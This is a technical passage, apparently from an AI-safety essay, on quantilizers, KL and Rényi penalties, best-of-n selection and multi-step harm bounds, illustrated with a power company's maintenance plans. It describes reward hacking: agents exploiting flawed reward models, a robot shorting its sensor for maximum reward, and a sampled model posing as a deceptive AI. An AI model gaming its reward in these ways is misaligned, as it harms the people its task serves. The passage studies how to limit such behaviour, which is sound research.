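The first term on the right doesn't depend on P, and the second is best when P = P*. The optimum therefore multiplies each plan's base probability by an exponential function of its score.

If U lies between 0 and 1, the exponential is at most exp(1/λ) and Z is at least 1, so no density ratio exceeds exp(1/λ). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives this bound, up to constant factors, for any reward with a known range. The hidden cost needs no upper limit, because the bound caps the density ratio. At λ = 0.2 the bound is about 148, which limits blackouts to 148 in a million plans, or about 1 in 6,700. But the bound loosens quickly as the penalty shrinks. At λ = 0.1 it is 22,026, which allows blackouts in 2.2 percent of plans, and below about λ = 0.072 it no longer limits blackouts at all.

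The penalty does better because it outweighs what the agent could gain by causing blackouts. Causing them 38 percent of the time could raise the agent's utility by at most about 0.38, but it would require 4.6 nats of deviation, which carries a penalty of 0.92 at λ = 0.2.

Under a limit on KL divergence, the agent has no such reason to deviate less than it is allowed to. Its best policy has the same exponential form, but λ takes the value that makes the divergence equal the limit. If every plan that causes a blackout scores 1 and every other plan scores 0, a limit of 4.6 nats is equivalent to λ = 0.075, and the agent causes a blackout with 38 percent probability. Developers often adjust the penalty weight during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which gives only the weaker guarantee of a limit.

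A less contrived proxy gives a less extreme result. Suppose savings follow the bell curve used earlier for the quantilizer, and the top-scoring millionth of the engineers' plans cause blackouts. An agent with a limit of 4.6 nats saves $1,303,500 per plan on average, and about 4 percent of its plans cause blackouts. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 saves $1,266,500 on average, and 0.01 percent of its plans cause blackouts. The first agent saves $37,000 more per plan but causes blackouts roughly 400 times as often.

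The exp(1/λ) bound also holds only if the agent finds the exact optimum. By the identity above, a policy whose objective is within ε of the best has a KL divergence from P* of up to ε/λ. With λ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, such a policy could cause blackouts in 1.4 percent of plans, almost a hundred times as many as the optimum could. Training may well fall short of the best objective by that much. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that some common ways of using a KL estimate in language-model training give biased gradients, even when the estimate is unbiased, and that the bias can destabilize training or make it collapse.

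### Catastrophic Goodhart

The exp(1/λ) bound requires a bounded score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what can happen without one. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Their results depend on whether these quantities are heavy-tailed under the base policy, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

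Their first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The construction raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t. Those outcomes are larger than t, so they add at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/s), where s is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/s) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

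For example, suppose scores are at least 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x³, which makes the average score 1.5. Raising the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 10,000 adds 150 to the average and produces a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats. If scores instead exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ, raising the probability of a score above a million to one in 10,000 would produce a divergence of about 100 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light tail, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average, and the possible gain approaches zero as the limit does.

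The theorem extends to language models if generating a token only appends it to the existing text and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the base model's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the base model in the limit. This failure is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

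The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so it can also apply to hidden costs. If the cost of the engineers' plans is heavy-tailed, no KL limit above zero bounds the agent's expected cost.

This result shows only that such a policy exists, and training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit under a fixed penalty weight, and that the true utility might too. They worry more about a cap on KL divergence, because an agent can make room under the cap for more extreme exploits of the reward function by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall.

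Light tails alone don't make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error X and the true utility V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then V grows without bound as the penalty weight approaches zero. The result can fail without independence, which they doubt holds in practice. In their counterexample, V follows a standard normal distribution, and X varies only when V is between −1 and 1. X averages zero at every value of V, but the highest proxy scores come from mediocre outcomes with large positive errors. Selecting for those scores leaves the average true utility at zero.

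They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed on random text and on text from a chat model, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence 1 percent of the time would have meant a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so there could still be a heavier tail further out.

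Designers can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range, which also restores the exp(1/λ) bound. Clipping can reduce performance, however. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would receive no extra reward for gains above the range and no extra penalty for losses below it.

### Between KL and a density ratio cap

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with a family that includes it, the Rényi divergences. For an order α above 1, the definition is

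D_α(P‖β) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ β(a) r(a)^α.

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the maximum density ratio as α goes to infinity. At α = 2, it equals the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. The divergence never falls as α rises, so the same numerical limit is at least as strict at a higher order.

Keeping only the blackout group in the sum gives a bound for every order:

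p ≤ (b exp(D_α))^((α−1)/α)

With b at one in a million and a limit of ln 100, the quantity in the outer brackets is 1 in 10,000. The bound is 1 in 100 at order 2 and about 1 in 4,000 at order 10, and it approaches 1 in 10,000 as the order goes to infinity. At order 1 the exponent is zero, so the formula gives only the trivial bound of 1.

The best policy under a Rényi limit changes with the order α in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues show that, unless the budget is large enough to pick only top-scoring plans, the density ratio is proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)) for plans whose score U is above some threshold t, and zero for plans below it. At order 2, the ratio above the threshold rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially. As α goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, so every plan above the threshold gets the same ratio and the agent becomes a quantilizer.

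These policies can keep the average score bounded on heavy-tailed distributions where a KL limit does not. In the example where scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, the variance is 0.75, so a chi-squared limit of 99 allows the average to rise by at most 8.6. The KL-limited agent raised it by 150 with a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. But the order of the divergence must be high enough for the tail. On this distribution, the construction of Kwa and colleagues still raises the average without bound at any order below 1.5.

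Zhang and colleagues prove a general bound on the gain in reward for tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. The bound covers heavy tails with θ below 1 but not power laws such as 1/x³. They also trained language models on rewards they had made heavy-tailed and on rewards open to attack through particular tokens. In both cases, higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to a better reward measure than a KL penalty did.

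Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty for a different problem, errors in a reward function learned from limited data. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without fitting a separate reward function. The target in DPO is the KL-penalized optimum, where λ ln r equals the reward plus a constant. Their method, χPO, replaces ln r with r + ln r, which is equivalent to adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty.

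This small change has a large effect on the highest density ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ln r can vary by up to 1/λ between answers under DPO, so r can grow exponentially in 1/λ. Under χPO, r + ln r can vary by up to 1/λ, and since at least one answer must have a ratio of 1 or less, the largest ratio is at most 1 + 1/λ. Halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises this ceiling from 6 to 11 and the KL optimum's ceiling from 148 to 22,026. Either penalty can give a ceiling near 100, with λ at about 0.01 for χPO or 0.22 for KL, but the same percentage error in λ changes the ceiling much less under χPO.

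Huang and colleagues give an example in which the chi-squared term makes a large difference. Suppose a starting model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent answer, worth 1, once in 2,000 times, and a terrible answer, worth 0, equally rarely. The rest of the time it gives a different answer that is also worth 0. There is a 13.5 percent chance that neither rare answer appears in 1,000 comparisons, and the learner might then mistakenly swap their rewards. At λ = 0.05, the KL optimum for the mistaken reward gives the terrible answer 96 percent of the time. With the chi-squared term, that probability is at most about 1 percent.

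### Pressure to loosen the penalty

Developers choose regularizers mainly for performance and stability, and these goals can conflict with limiting rare harms. *CARE-RFT* (2026) criticizes the KL penalty because it grows without bound where the starting model gives a token almost no probability. The paper argues that new reasoning strategies are found there, and reports larger gains on a mathematics benchmark without the penalty. However, the penalty helped the model stay factual and well calibrated.

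*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) finds that standard KL and total variation penalties can both underperform, and proposes a smoother regularizer based on a two-outcome version of total variation. This may make training more stable, but a limit on total variation alone gives almost no protection against rare events. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses learning under a class of penalties that includes KL and total variation. Its theory can help make learning efficient with either penalty, but the two still allow very different amounts of harm.

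None of these measures distinguishes an improbable proof from an improbable blackout. If designers loosen the penalty so that a model can find the proof, they also loosen it for the blackout, unless they have another way to tell the two apart.

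## Approximating a quantilizer by sampling

The definition of a quantilizer assumes that the designers know the probability of every possible plan. Nobody can list all the plans that engineers might write, but a generative model trained on their past work can produce new ones, and these samples are enough to approximate a quantilizer. Suppose for now that the model generates each plan exactly as often as the engineers would, so that β still equals τ.

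The company draws N plans from the model, scores them by U, keeps the top k, and picks one of those at random. For q = 0.01, it could draw 1,000 plans and pick one of the best ten. Each of the ten has a one in ten chance of being chosen, and no plan has a negative hidden cost, so

E[C(chosen plan)] ≤ (1/k) E[C(a₁) + … + C(a_N)] = (N/k) E_β[C].

With N = 1,000 and k = 10, the ceiling on expected harm is 100 times the engineers' average, the same as for the ideal quantilizer. Sampling performs slightly worse because the chosen plan outranks 99.45 percent of the engineers' plans on average, compared with 99.5 percent for the ideal version.

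Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrived at the same sampler while studying language models. They looked for the policy that maximizes learned reward minus a penalty on any density ratio above M. If the penalty is heavy enough, the best policy keeps its density ratio at or below M and samples from the top 1/M of the base distribution. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they don't call it one. They prove that drawing N answers and picking from the top N/M loses at most 1/N in win rate, the chance that the chosen answer outscores a fresh draw from the base.

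The company could instead estimate the cut-off score once, then draw plans one at a time until one scores above it. This takes about 1/q draws for each accepted plan, but errors in the cut-off weaken the bound. If the company uses the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores as the cut-off, the ceiling averages 111 instead of 100, because some batches give a cut-off that is too high.

### Best-of-n

Developers of language models more often use best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. This is the sampler above with k = 1, so its expected hidden cost is at most n times the base's. The bound also follows directly, because the chosen answer is one of the n and its cost can't exceed their total.

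We can compare best-of-n with a quantilizer by giving each plan a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the engineers' plans that it outscores. If there are no ties, ranks are uniform under β. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the rank of the best draw has density n uⁿ⁻¹. Since ranks have density 1 under β, this is also the density ratio of best-of-n to β, and it reaches its maximum of n at u = 1. The best draw's average rank is n/(n + 1), and the KL divergence of best-of-n from β is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

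| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Average rank by proxy utility | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Average saving on the earlier bell curve | $1,250,800 | $1,266,500 |
| Chance of a plan outside the top hundredth | 37% | 0% |
| KL divergence from β | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |

The quantilizer saves more than best-of-n under the same ceiling, as the optimality theorem implies. Varying q traces out what the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* calls the "pareto frontier" of proxy score and guaranteed hidden cost, and best-of-n lies slightly inside it. Best-of-n would need about 160 draws to match the quantilizer's average saving, which would raise its ceiling to 160.

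Best-of-100 has the lower KL divergence, but this doesn't make it safer in the worst case. If the top-scoring millionth of the engineers' plans cause blackouts, about one in 10,000 plans chosen by either method will cause a blackout.

### Training on the top fraction

Carey approximated a quantilizer differently, by training networks to copy only the highest-scoring recordings. Carey made all 901 recordings of the car by playing the game manually. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the hopping robot over about four hours, and the pinball games came from a public dataset. The experiments tested q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds.

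As q fell, the proxy score rose for the car and the robot but showed no clear trend in pinball, where q = 0.01 left only about four games to copy.

The robot was the only task where a quantilizer clearly beat imitation, but its controller was far from a real quantilizer. Carey's networks predicted a distribution over movements of each joint, and the robot made the average movement instead of sampling one. If people sometimes push a joint forward and sometimes back, the average movement may be to hold it still, which none of them would do. No ceiling on the density ratio applies to such an agent, so the result doesn't test the cost bound, though it is evidence that imitating good examples can help.

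Training on filtered examples avoids the computation that repeated sampling requires, but it loses the exact guarantee. In the comments on a Forethought newsletter post, one of its authors described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

### When the reward model is wrong

Best-of-n usually relies on a reward model, a learned predictor of how good an answer is. With a larger n, the search is more likely to turn up an answer that the model badly overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the resulting loss as regret, the gap in true reward between the chosen answers and those of some better policy. Up to constants, and for large enough N, they prove that

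regret ≤ (coverage × a logarithmic factor)/N + √(N ε²),

where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Coverage is the better policy's average density ratio relative to the base model, so it is large when the base model rarely gives the answers that policy would give. The first term shrinks as more draws turn up better answers. In the second, ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary draws from the base.

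The second term comes from applying the cost bound with squared error as the cost. Squared error is never negative, so its average over the chosen answers is at most N times its average under the base, and taking the square root bounds the typical error. With ε = 0.01, the term is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1 for 10,000, at which point it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the regret grows in proportion to √N, apart from logarithmic factors. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the win rate measured by the reward model still climbs towards 1, as N/(N + 1).

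Huang and colleagues tested this on mathematics and science questions, using 8,192 draws from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. On a set of school mathematics problems, selection with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while selection with the largest raised it by 13.1 percent. Both used the same number of draws, so whether heavy selection helps depends a great deal on the reward model.

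Sriraman and Block give a more favourable account of best-of-n, judging it by win rate and measuring the reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because the hard cases for expected reward involve rare answers with large errors, which hardly affect a win rate. Those are the cases that matter for the electricity company, though, and win rate ignores their severity, since a plan that blacks out a city counts as one lost comparison, the same as a plan that wastes an afternoon.

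Too many draws can still lower the win rate. If the reward model misorders one in 1,000 pairs of ordinary answers, it may misorder up to one in ten pairs of a best-of-100 answer and an ordinary one. With 1,000 draws, it may misorder all such pairs. Sriraman and Block's sampler with M = 100 keeps the limit at one in ten even if it draws a million answers, because the extra draws only estimate the same cut-off more precisely.

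### Does performance have a single peak?

In experiments, true quality often rises with n and then falls. To explain this pattern, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a theorem that the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The turning point can be a peak, which the paper calls reward hacking, or a trough.

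They state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the company's good plans rank between the top tenth and the top thousandth by proxy score. Plans ranked higher are worthless, except for the top millionth, which are excellent. Best-of-50 then finds a good plan about 95 percent of the time, best-of-100,000 less than 10 percent of the time, and best-of-10,000,000 almost always, so quality rises, falls and rises again as the number of samples grows. The theorem's single peak follows if true quality rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases, which may be a fair description of many reward models.

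Khalaf and colleagues found that a small disagreement between the proxy and the true reward was enough to make best-of-n do worse than a softer selection rule. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy inaccurate only for the top 5 percent of them. From about 50 draws onwards, the softer rule with a well-chosen setting got roughly 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases after corrupting a quarter of the labels. In some runs, best-of-n helped at first and then did harm.

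Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured safety directly in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. In 60 simulated cases with rules such as avoiding a person's hand, they tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A verifier simulated each candidate movement and scored it for safety and progress. They then introduced errors into the verifier's simulation by misplacing objects or by making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

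Across all cases, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3 to 4.5 percent with a perfect verifier, but only to 9.1 percent with a faulty one. In some tasks, more search increased violations. When the robot had to place a banana and the verifier underestimated the arm's response, violations rose from four of ten episodes with five candidates to eight of ten with 50. The researchers selected that task because it showed a strong effect, and ten episodes is a small sample.

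Filtering out every candidate that the verifier classified as unsafe didn't solve the problem. With misplaced objects, the number of decisions at which the filtered search chose an unsafe movement that the verifier had classified as safe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. This is far less than the fifteenfold rise in the harm bound, so the worst case was not typical. But the bound is no help at this error rate. A 10 percent rate of harm makes it useless even for a single choice once there are about ten candidates, and the robot chose again every five control steps.

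### Softer selection

Designers can keep a large pool of candidates without always choosing the highest-scoring one. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates, each with probability proportional to exp(λU). At λ = 0 it samples from the base distribution, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Any rule that returns one of n independent draws from the base distribution has expected harm at most n times that of the base distribution. Softmax selection, which picks each draw with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), can tighten this bound. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a draw is most likely to be selected when it scores 1 and the others score 0, so the density ratio never exceeds n e^λ/(n − 1 + e^λ). With 100 draws and λ = 3, this limit is about 17.

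Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws one answer plus N more, where N is Poisson-distributed with mean μ, and returns the answer with the highest proxy score. Its ceiling is μ + 1, the average number of draws. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score, so it closely approximates the KL-penalized optimum without training.

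The HedgeTune algorithm chooses n, λ or μ by finding the point where more selection stops raising true reward. It needs a sample of answers with known true rewards, perhaps from a more expensive judge. Such a sample can reveal common errors in a proxy, but it can easily miss rare ones. If one plan in a million causes a blackout, a sample of 10,000 plans has only a 1 percent chance of containing one that does. Tuning for average quality therefore doesn't replace a ceiling on the density ratio.

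Huang and colleagues approximate the optimum under a chi-squared penalty by rejection sampling, accepting each answer with a probability that rises linearly with its score above a threshold. The penalty weight sets how strongly the method favors high scores, so drawing more answers doesn't weaken the guarantee. With the weakest reward model in the school mathematics test, the method turned the 5.6 percent loss into a gain of 0.9 percent, which was within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, it did slightly worse than best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers whose reward is uncertain. This may remove known weaknesses of a reward model, but it can't flag a harm that the model misses with low uncertainty.

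In the robot study, soft selection from 75 candidates gave modest improvements. When the verifier underestimated the arm's response, the best setting lowered violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent and raised safe completions from 48.7 to 53.0 percent. Khattar and colleagues found that no single setting was best on both measures for every kind of error.

### Does quantilizing buy enough?

The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to the underlying generative model, because it makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. On this view, a single sample is about as safe and capable as a person. Taking the best of many samples can produce the work of a great biologist on their best day, but it is also more likely to select an unusual output, in which the model might be writing as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

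Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Drawing 1/q samples gives log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so each extra bit requires twice as many draws. A hundred draws give 6.6 bits, and a million give 20. On the company's bell curve, going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the average saving from $1,250,800 to about $1,385,000 and multiplies the ceiling on harm by 100. A better reward model wouldn't help much. *From Curiosity to Caution* shows that when true rewards are normally distributed, even perfect selection from N draws gains at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The post concludes that developers would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer.

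A related argument holds that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a very short output. In a fixed list of random plans, one of the top fraction q will probably appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries, so an optimizer can identify it with slightly more than log₂(1/q) bits. Conversely, an optimizer limited to m bits can produce only about 2ᵐ plans. If the base distribution gives each of them a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵐ, a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q does at least as well as the best of them. Quantilization would then be no safer than restricting an AI's output channel, an older idea that many safety researchers consider inadequate.

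The second half of this argument depends on the base distribution. A distribution over short computer programs may well give substantial probability to every short plan, including "seize the neighbouring network". The engineers' distribution doesn't, because there are short plans they would almost never write.

The first half describes well why sampling is safe. In best-of-100, the optimizer only chooses which of the 100 sampled plans to use. Even a malicious optimizer that knows exactly which plans cause blackouts can cause one only if the model happens to include such a plan among the 100, which happens about once in 10,000 times. The guarantee therefore holds even if the reward model is corrupted, and it covers any hidden cost that is never negative. The proof needs only a finite average cost under the base distribution, which answers a commenter's worry on the post that the guarantee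 disappears if a single action's hidden cost can be unlimited.

Another commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other ways of getting more out of an AI when the base is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering, not to make generative models safer. Whether this helps depends on how common success is compared with harm. If one engineer's plan in 100 is good enough and one in a million causes a blackout, 100 draws will usually contain a good plan, and the risk stays below one in 10,000. If the company needs a plan so clever that the engineers would write it only once in a million times, it has to draw about a million plans for a 63 percent chance of seeing one. Those draws are equally likely to include a plan that causes a blackout, and the bound no longer limits the chance that the agent chooses it.

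## Bounds over long sequences of decisions

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 multiplies the expected harm of a single decision by at most 10. But an agent that runs a power network makes many decisions, and each can affect the next. Depending on how the harms combine, the bound for the whole sequence may still be a factor of 10, or it may be so high that it rules nothing out.

### How density ratios multiply

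Suppose the engineers build each maintenance plan from six daily decisions, and one in a million of the finished plans causes a blackout. An agent could quantilize each day's decision separately. If a₁ to a₆ are the decisions in some plan, the density ratio of the whole plan is

Q(a₁)/β(a₁) × Q(a₂ | a₁)/β(a₂ | a₁) × … × Q(a₆ | a₁, …, a₅)/β(a₆ | a₁, …, a₅).

Events outside the agent's control, such as the weather, don't affect this ratio. Given what has happened so far, they are equally likely whether the agent or the engineers are deciding, so their probabilities cancel. Each remaining factor can be as high as 1/q, so the ratio can reach (1/q)ᵀ over T decisions. With q = 0.1 and T = 6, it can reach a million, which raises the bound on the probability of a blackout to 1.

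An agent can reach this limit. Suppose six power lines supply a city, and a different one comes up for repair each day. One time in ten, independently of the other days, the engineers switch that day's line off for the rest of the week. The city needs only one working line, so the engineers black it out once in a million weeks. If switching the line off scores highest every day, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so every day and blacks out the city every week, although the engineers often make each of those decisions.

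The company could restore the guarantee by selecting less at each step. To keep the ratio for the whole plan at or below M, it needs q to be at least M^(−1/T). For a ceiling of 100, the minimum q is about 0.46 with six decisions and about 0.955 with a hundred.

Selecting this weakly at each decision gains little. Suppose a plan's savings are the sum of 100 independent and equally variable amounts, one per decision, and the total follows the earlier bell curve. Quantilizing every decision at q = 0.955 raises the average saving to about $1,099,000. Quantilizing once over finished plans, at q = 0.01, has the same ceiling of 100 but raises the average saving to $1,266,500.

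### Quantilizing once over whole plans

Taylor compared the two approaches in a pair of games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes the pair of numbers with q = 1/8, it picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its average total is 1.67, and no pair is more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it instead quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, both numbers are above 0.875 and the average total rises to 1.875, but a pair can be up to 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair with q = 1/64 has the same limit of 64 and a slightly higher average total of 1.88.

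Selecting whole plans therefore uses a given ceiling more efficiently, but the agent must commit in advance. It has to compare complete policies, including instructions for storms and equipment failures, and then follow the one it draws. The ceiling also applies only to the period the policy covers. With q = 0.01, the ratio for a year can reach 100 to the power of 52 if the agent draws a new policy every week, but the ceiling stays at 100 if it draws one policy for the whole year. The engineers' own risk over 52 weeks is about 52 in a million, so the agent's risk under the year-long policy is at most about half a percent.

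### When the factor stays at 1/q

Taylor also found a case where an agent can quantilize every decision without the ceiling growing. The agent plays a series of independent games, and the total hidden cost is the sum of a non-negative cost c from each. Then

E_Q[C] = Σ E_Q[c(a_t)] ≤ Σ E_β[c(a_t)]/q = E_β[C]/q.

With q = 0.1, an agent that makes 52 weekly plans a year causes at most 520 blackouts per million years on average, compared with the engineers' 52. Both totals grow with the number of plans, but the agent's expected total is never more than 10 times the engineers'.

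The equalities require costs to be additive, with no extra harm when particular choices coincide. The inequality requires the agent's earlier choices to leave the later games unchanged. Otherwise, the agent might face more dangerous situations than the engineers do, and a cap on its choices within each situation wouldn't correct for that. The costs don't have to be statistically independent, because expected values add either way. For example, the proof still holds if a heatwave makes every plan in July riskier.

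The six lines violate the assumption that costs add up, because each repair is harmless alone. Taylor gave a more extreme example, in which an AI buys or sells one share every minute and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program, which could be the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade has a density ratio above 2, so a company that assumed additive costs would conclude that the trader was at most twice as harmful as random trading. Quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't produce that code, but the assumption of additive costs would permit an agent that did.

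### Capping the time spent in each state

An agent's earlier choices can also make later situations more dangerous, even when the total cost is exactly the sum of the costs of individual decisions. Suppose a transformer has heat levels from 0 to 20. Running it hard for a day raises the level by one and running it lightly lowers it by one, within those limits. Every day at level 20 brings a blackout. The engineers run the transformer hard on a third of days, whatever its level, and in the long run it spends one day in 2.1 million at level 20. An agent that runs it hard on 40 percent of days, whatever its level, has a density ratio of at most 1.2 for each decision. Yet in the long run its transformer spends one day in 10,000 at level 20, which is 210 times the engineers' share.

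Kosoy's extension of quantilization limits these shares directly. She models the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, non-negative penalty P(s). Both add up over time, usually with less weight on later steps.

The occupancy measure Z_π(s) is the share of this weighted time that a policy π spends in state s. As in Kosoy's game for a single plan, the adversary's penalty averages at most 1 under the trusted policy τ, and the agent maximizes the worst-case average of R − ηP. For any policy, that worst case is

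E_Zπ[R] − η × (the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_τ(s)).

The proof is the same as for a single decision, with states in place of plans. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. If the trusted policy is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state, the best guaranteed value converges to a limit as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

An agent could run the transformer hard at levels 0 and 1 and lightly from level 2 upwards. After the first day, the transformer alternates between levels 1 and 2 and never approaches 20. The engineers' transformer is at level 2 on an eighth of days and the agent's is there on half of days, so the largest ratio is 4. This agent runs the transformer hard on half of days, more often than the agent with a ratio of 210. It also departs further from the engineers on individual decisions, because at level 1 it is three times as likely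 as the engineers to run the transformer hard.

Kosoy calls a policy with the best worst case "quantilal". Finding one isn't as simple as picking from the top fraction, because the agent can't produce every distribution over states. But the agent doesn't need to remember its history, because some policy that depends only on the time and the current state spends the same share of time in each state as the quantilal policy does. If the weight on later steps falls by a constant factor at each step, a stationary policy, which ignores the time too, is enough.

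Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, however, a quantilal policy may have to choose at random. For example, an MDP with a single choice among different outcomes reduces to ordinary quantilization.

Kosoy proved that a computer can find a quantilal policy in polynomial time. One way to do this is to solve for a ceiling M and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The time flowing into each state must match the time flowing out, after adjusting for the starting state and the weight on later steps. The agent's total share of time in each state must also be at most M times the trusted policy's. These conditions are linear, and so is the objective, average reward minus ηM, so standard linear programming methods can solve the problem in polynomial time. In each state, the agent then picks actions in proportion to their shares. This method requires knowing the transition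 probabilities and the trusted policy's occupancy measure (its share of time in each state) in advance.

### What a state-based penalty excludes

The penalty can depend on a combination of past decisions only if the state records that combination. This is easy for the six lines, because only 64 combinations of them can be off. The trader's state would need to include the recorded file, which has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible versions, too many for an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states. Even on the transformer, a harm that depended on both the heat level and the day's load would need states that record both, which would raise the alternating agent's largest ratio from 4 to 6.

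An additive penalty also depends on the total duration of harm, however many events there are. If every hour of blackout has the same penalty, a hundred one-hour blackouts get the same total penalty as one blackout that lasts a hundred hours, apart from the lower weight on later steps. People may regard the single long blackout as far worse, but designers can make the penalty reflect this only if the state records how long the power has been off.

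The weight on later steps matters too. If it falls by 1 percent per day, a permanent collapse that begins on day 1,000 counts only 0.004 percent as much as one that begins immediately. The theorem limits the agent's weighted harm relative to the engineers', but weighted harm may be a poor measure of what a city loses.

### Random choices when the reward signal is wrong

An agent can also avoid multiplying density ratios by making one random choice and sticking to it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this approach for agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

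True rewards range from 0 to 1, and regret is the true reward per step that an agent loses compared with the best policy. If any state could be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst-case regret would be at least half the maximum possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the n states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that for every threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of states have a reward below δ. Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximizes its observed reward can have regret close to 1, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the corruption.

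Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)n states qualify and at most m of them are corrupt, so its average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/n), which gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and the regret is at most about 0.06. About half of this bound comes from accepting rewards slightly below the maximum, and the rest from a 3.2 percent chance of settling in a corrupt state.

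This agent resembles a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.032. A uniform base works here because the assumptions make good states common and corrupt states rare, so the agent doesn't need to be very selective.

Most agents have to keep moving between states to earn high rewards. Choosing at random among their high-scoring policies doesn't reliably avoid corrupt rewards, because there may be many ways to enter and leave the same corrupt state, and all the best policies may use it. Everitt and colleagues instead choose among policies that collect their rewards from separate sets of states, and they give a policy a higher probability the more states support it. Their bound is much weaker when agents spend most of their time travelling between rewards. The method also requires an estimate of the value of every stationary policy, which they acknowledge is impractical.

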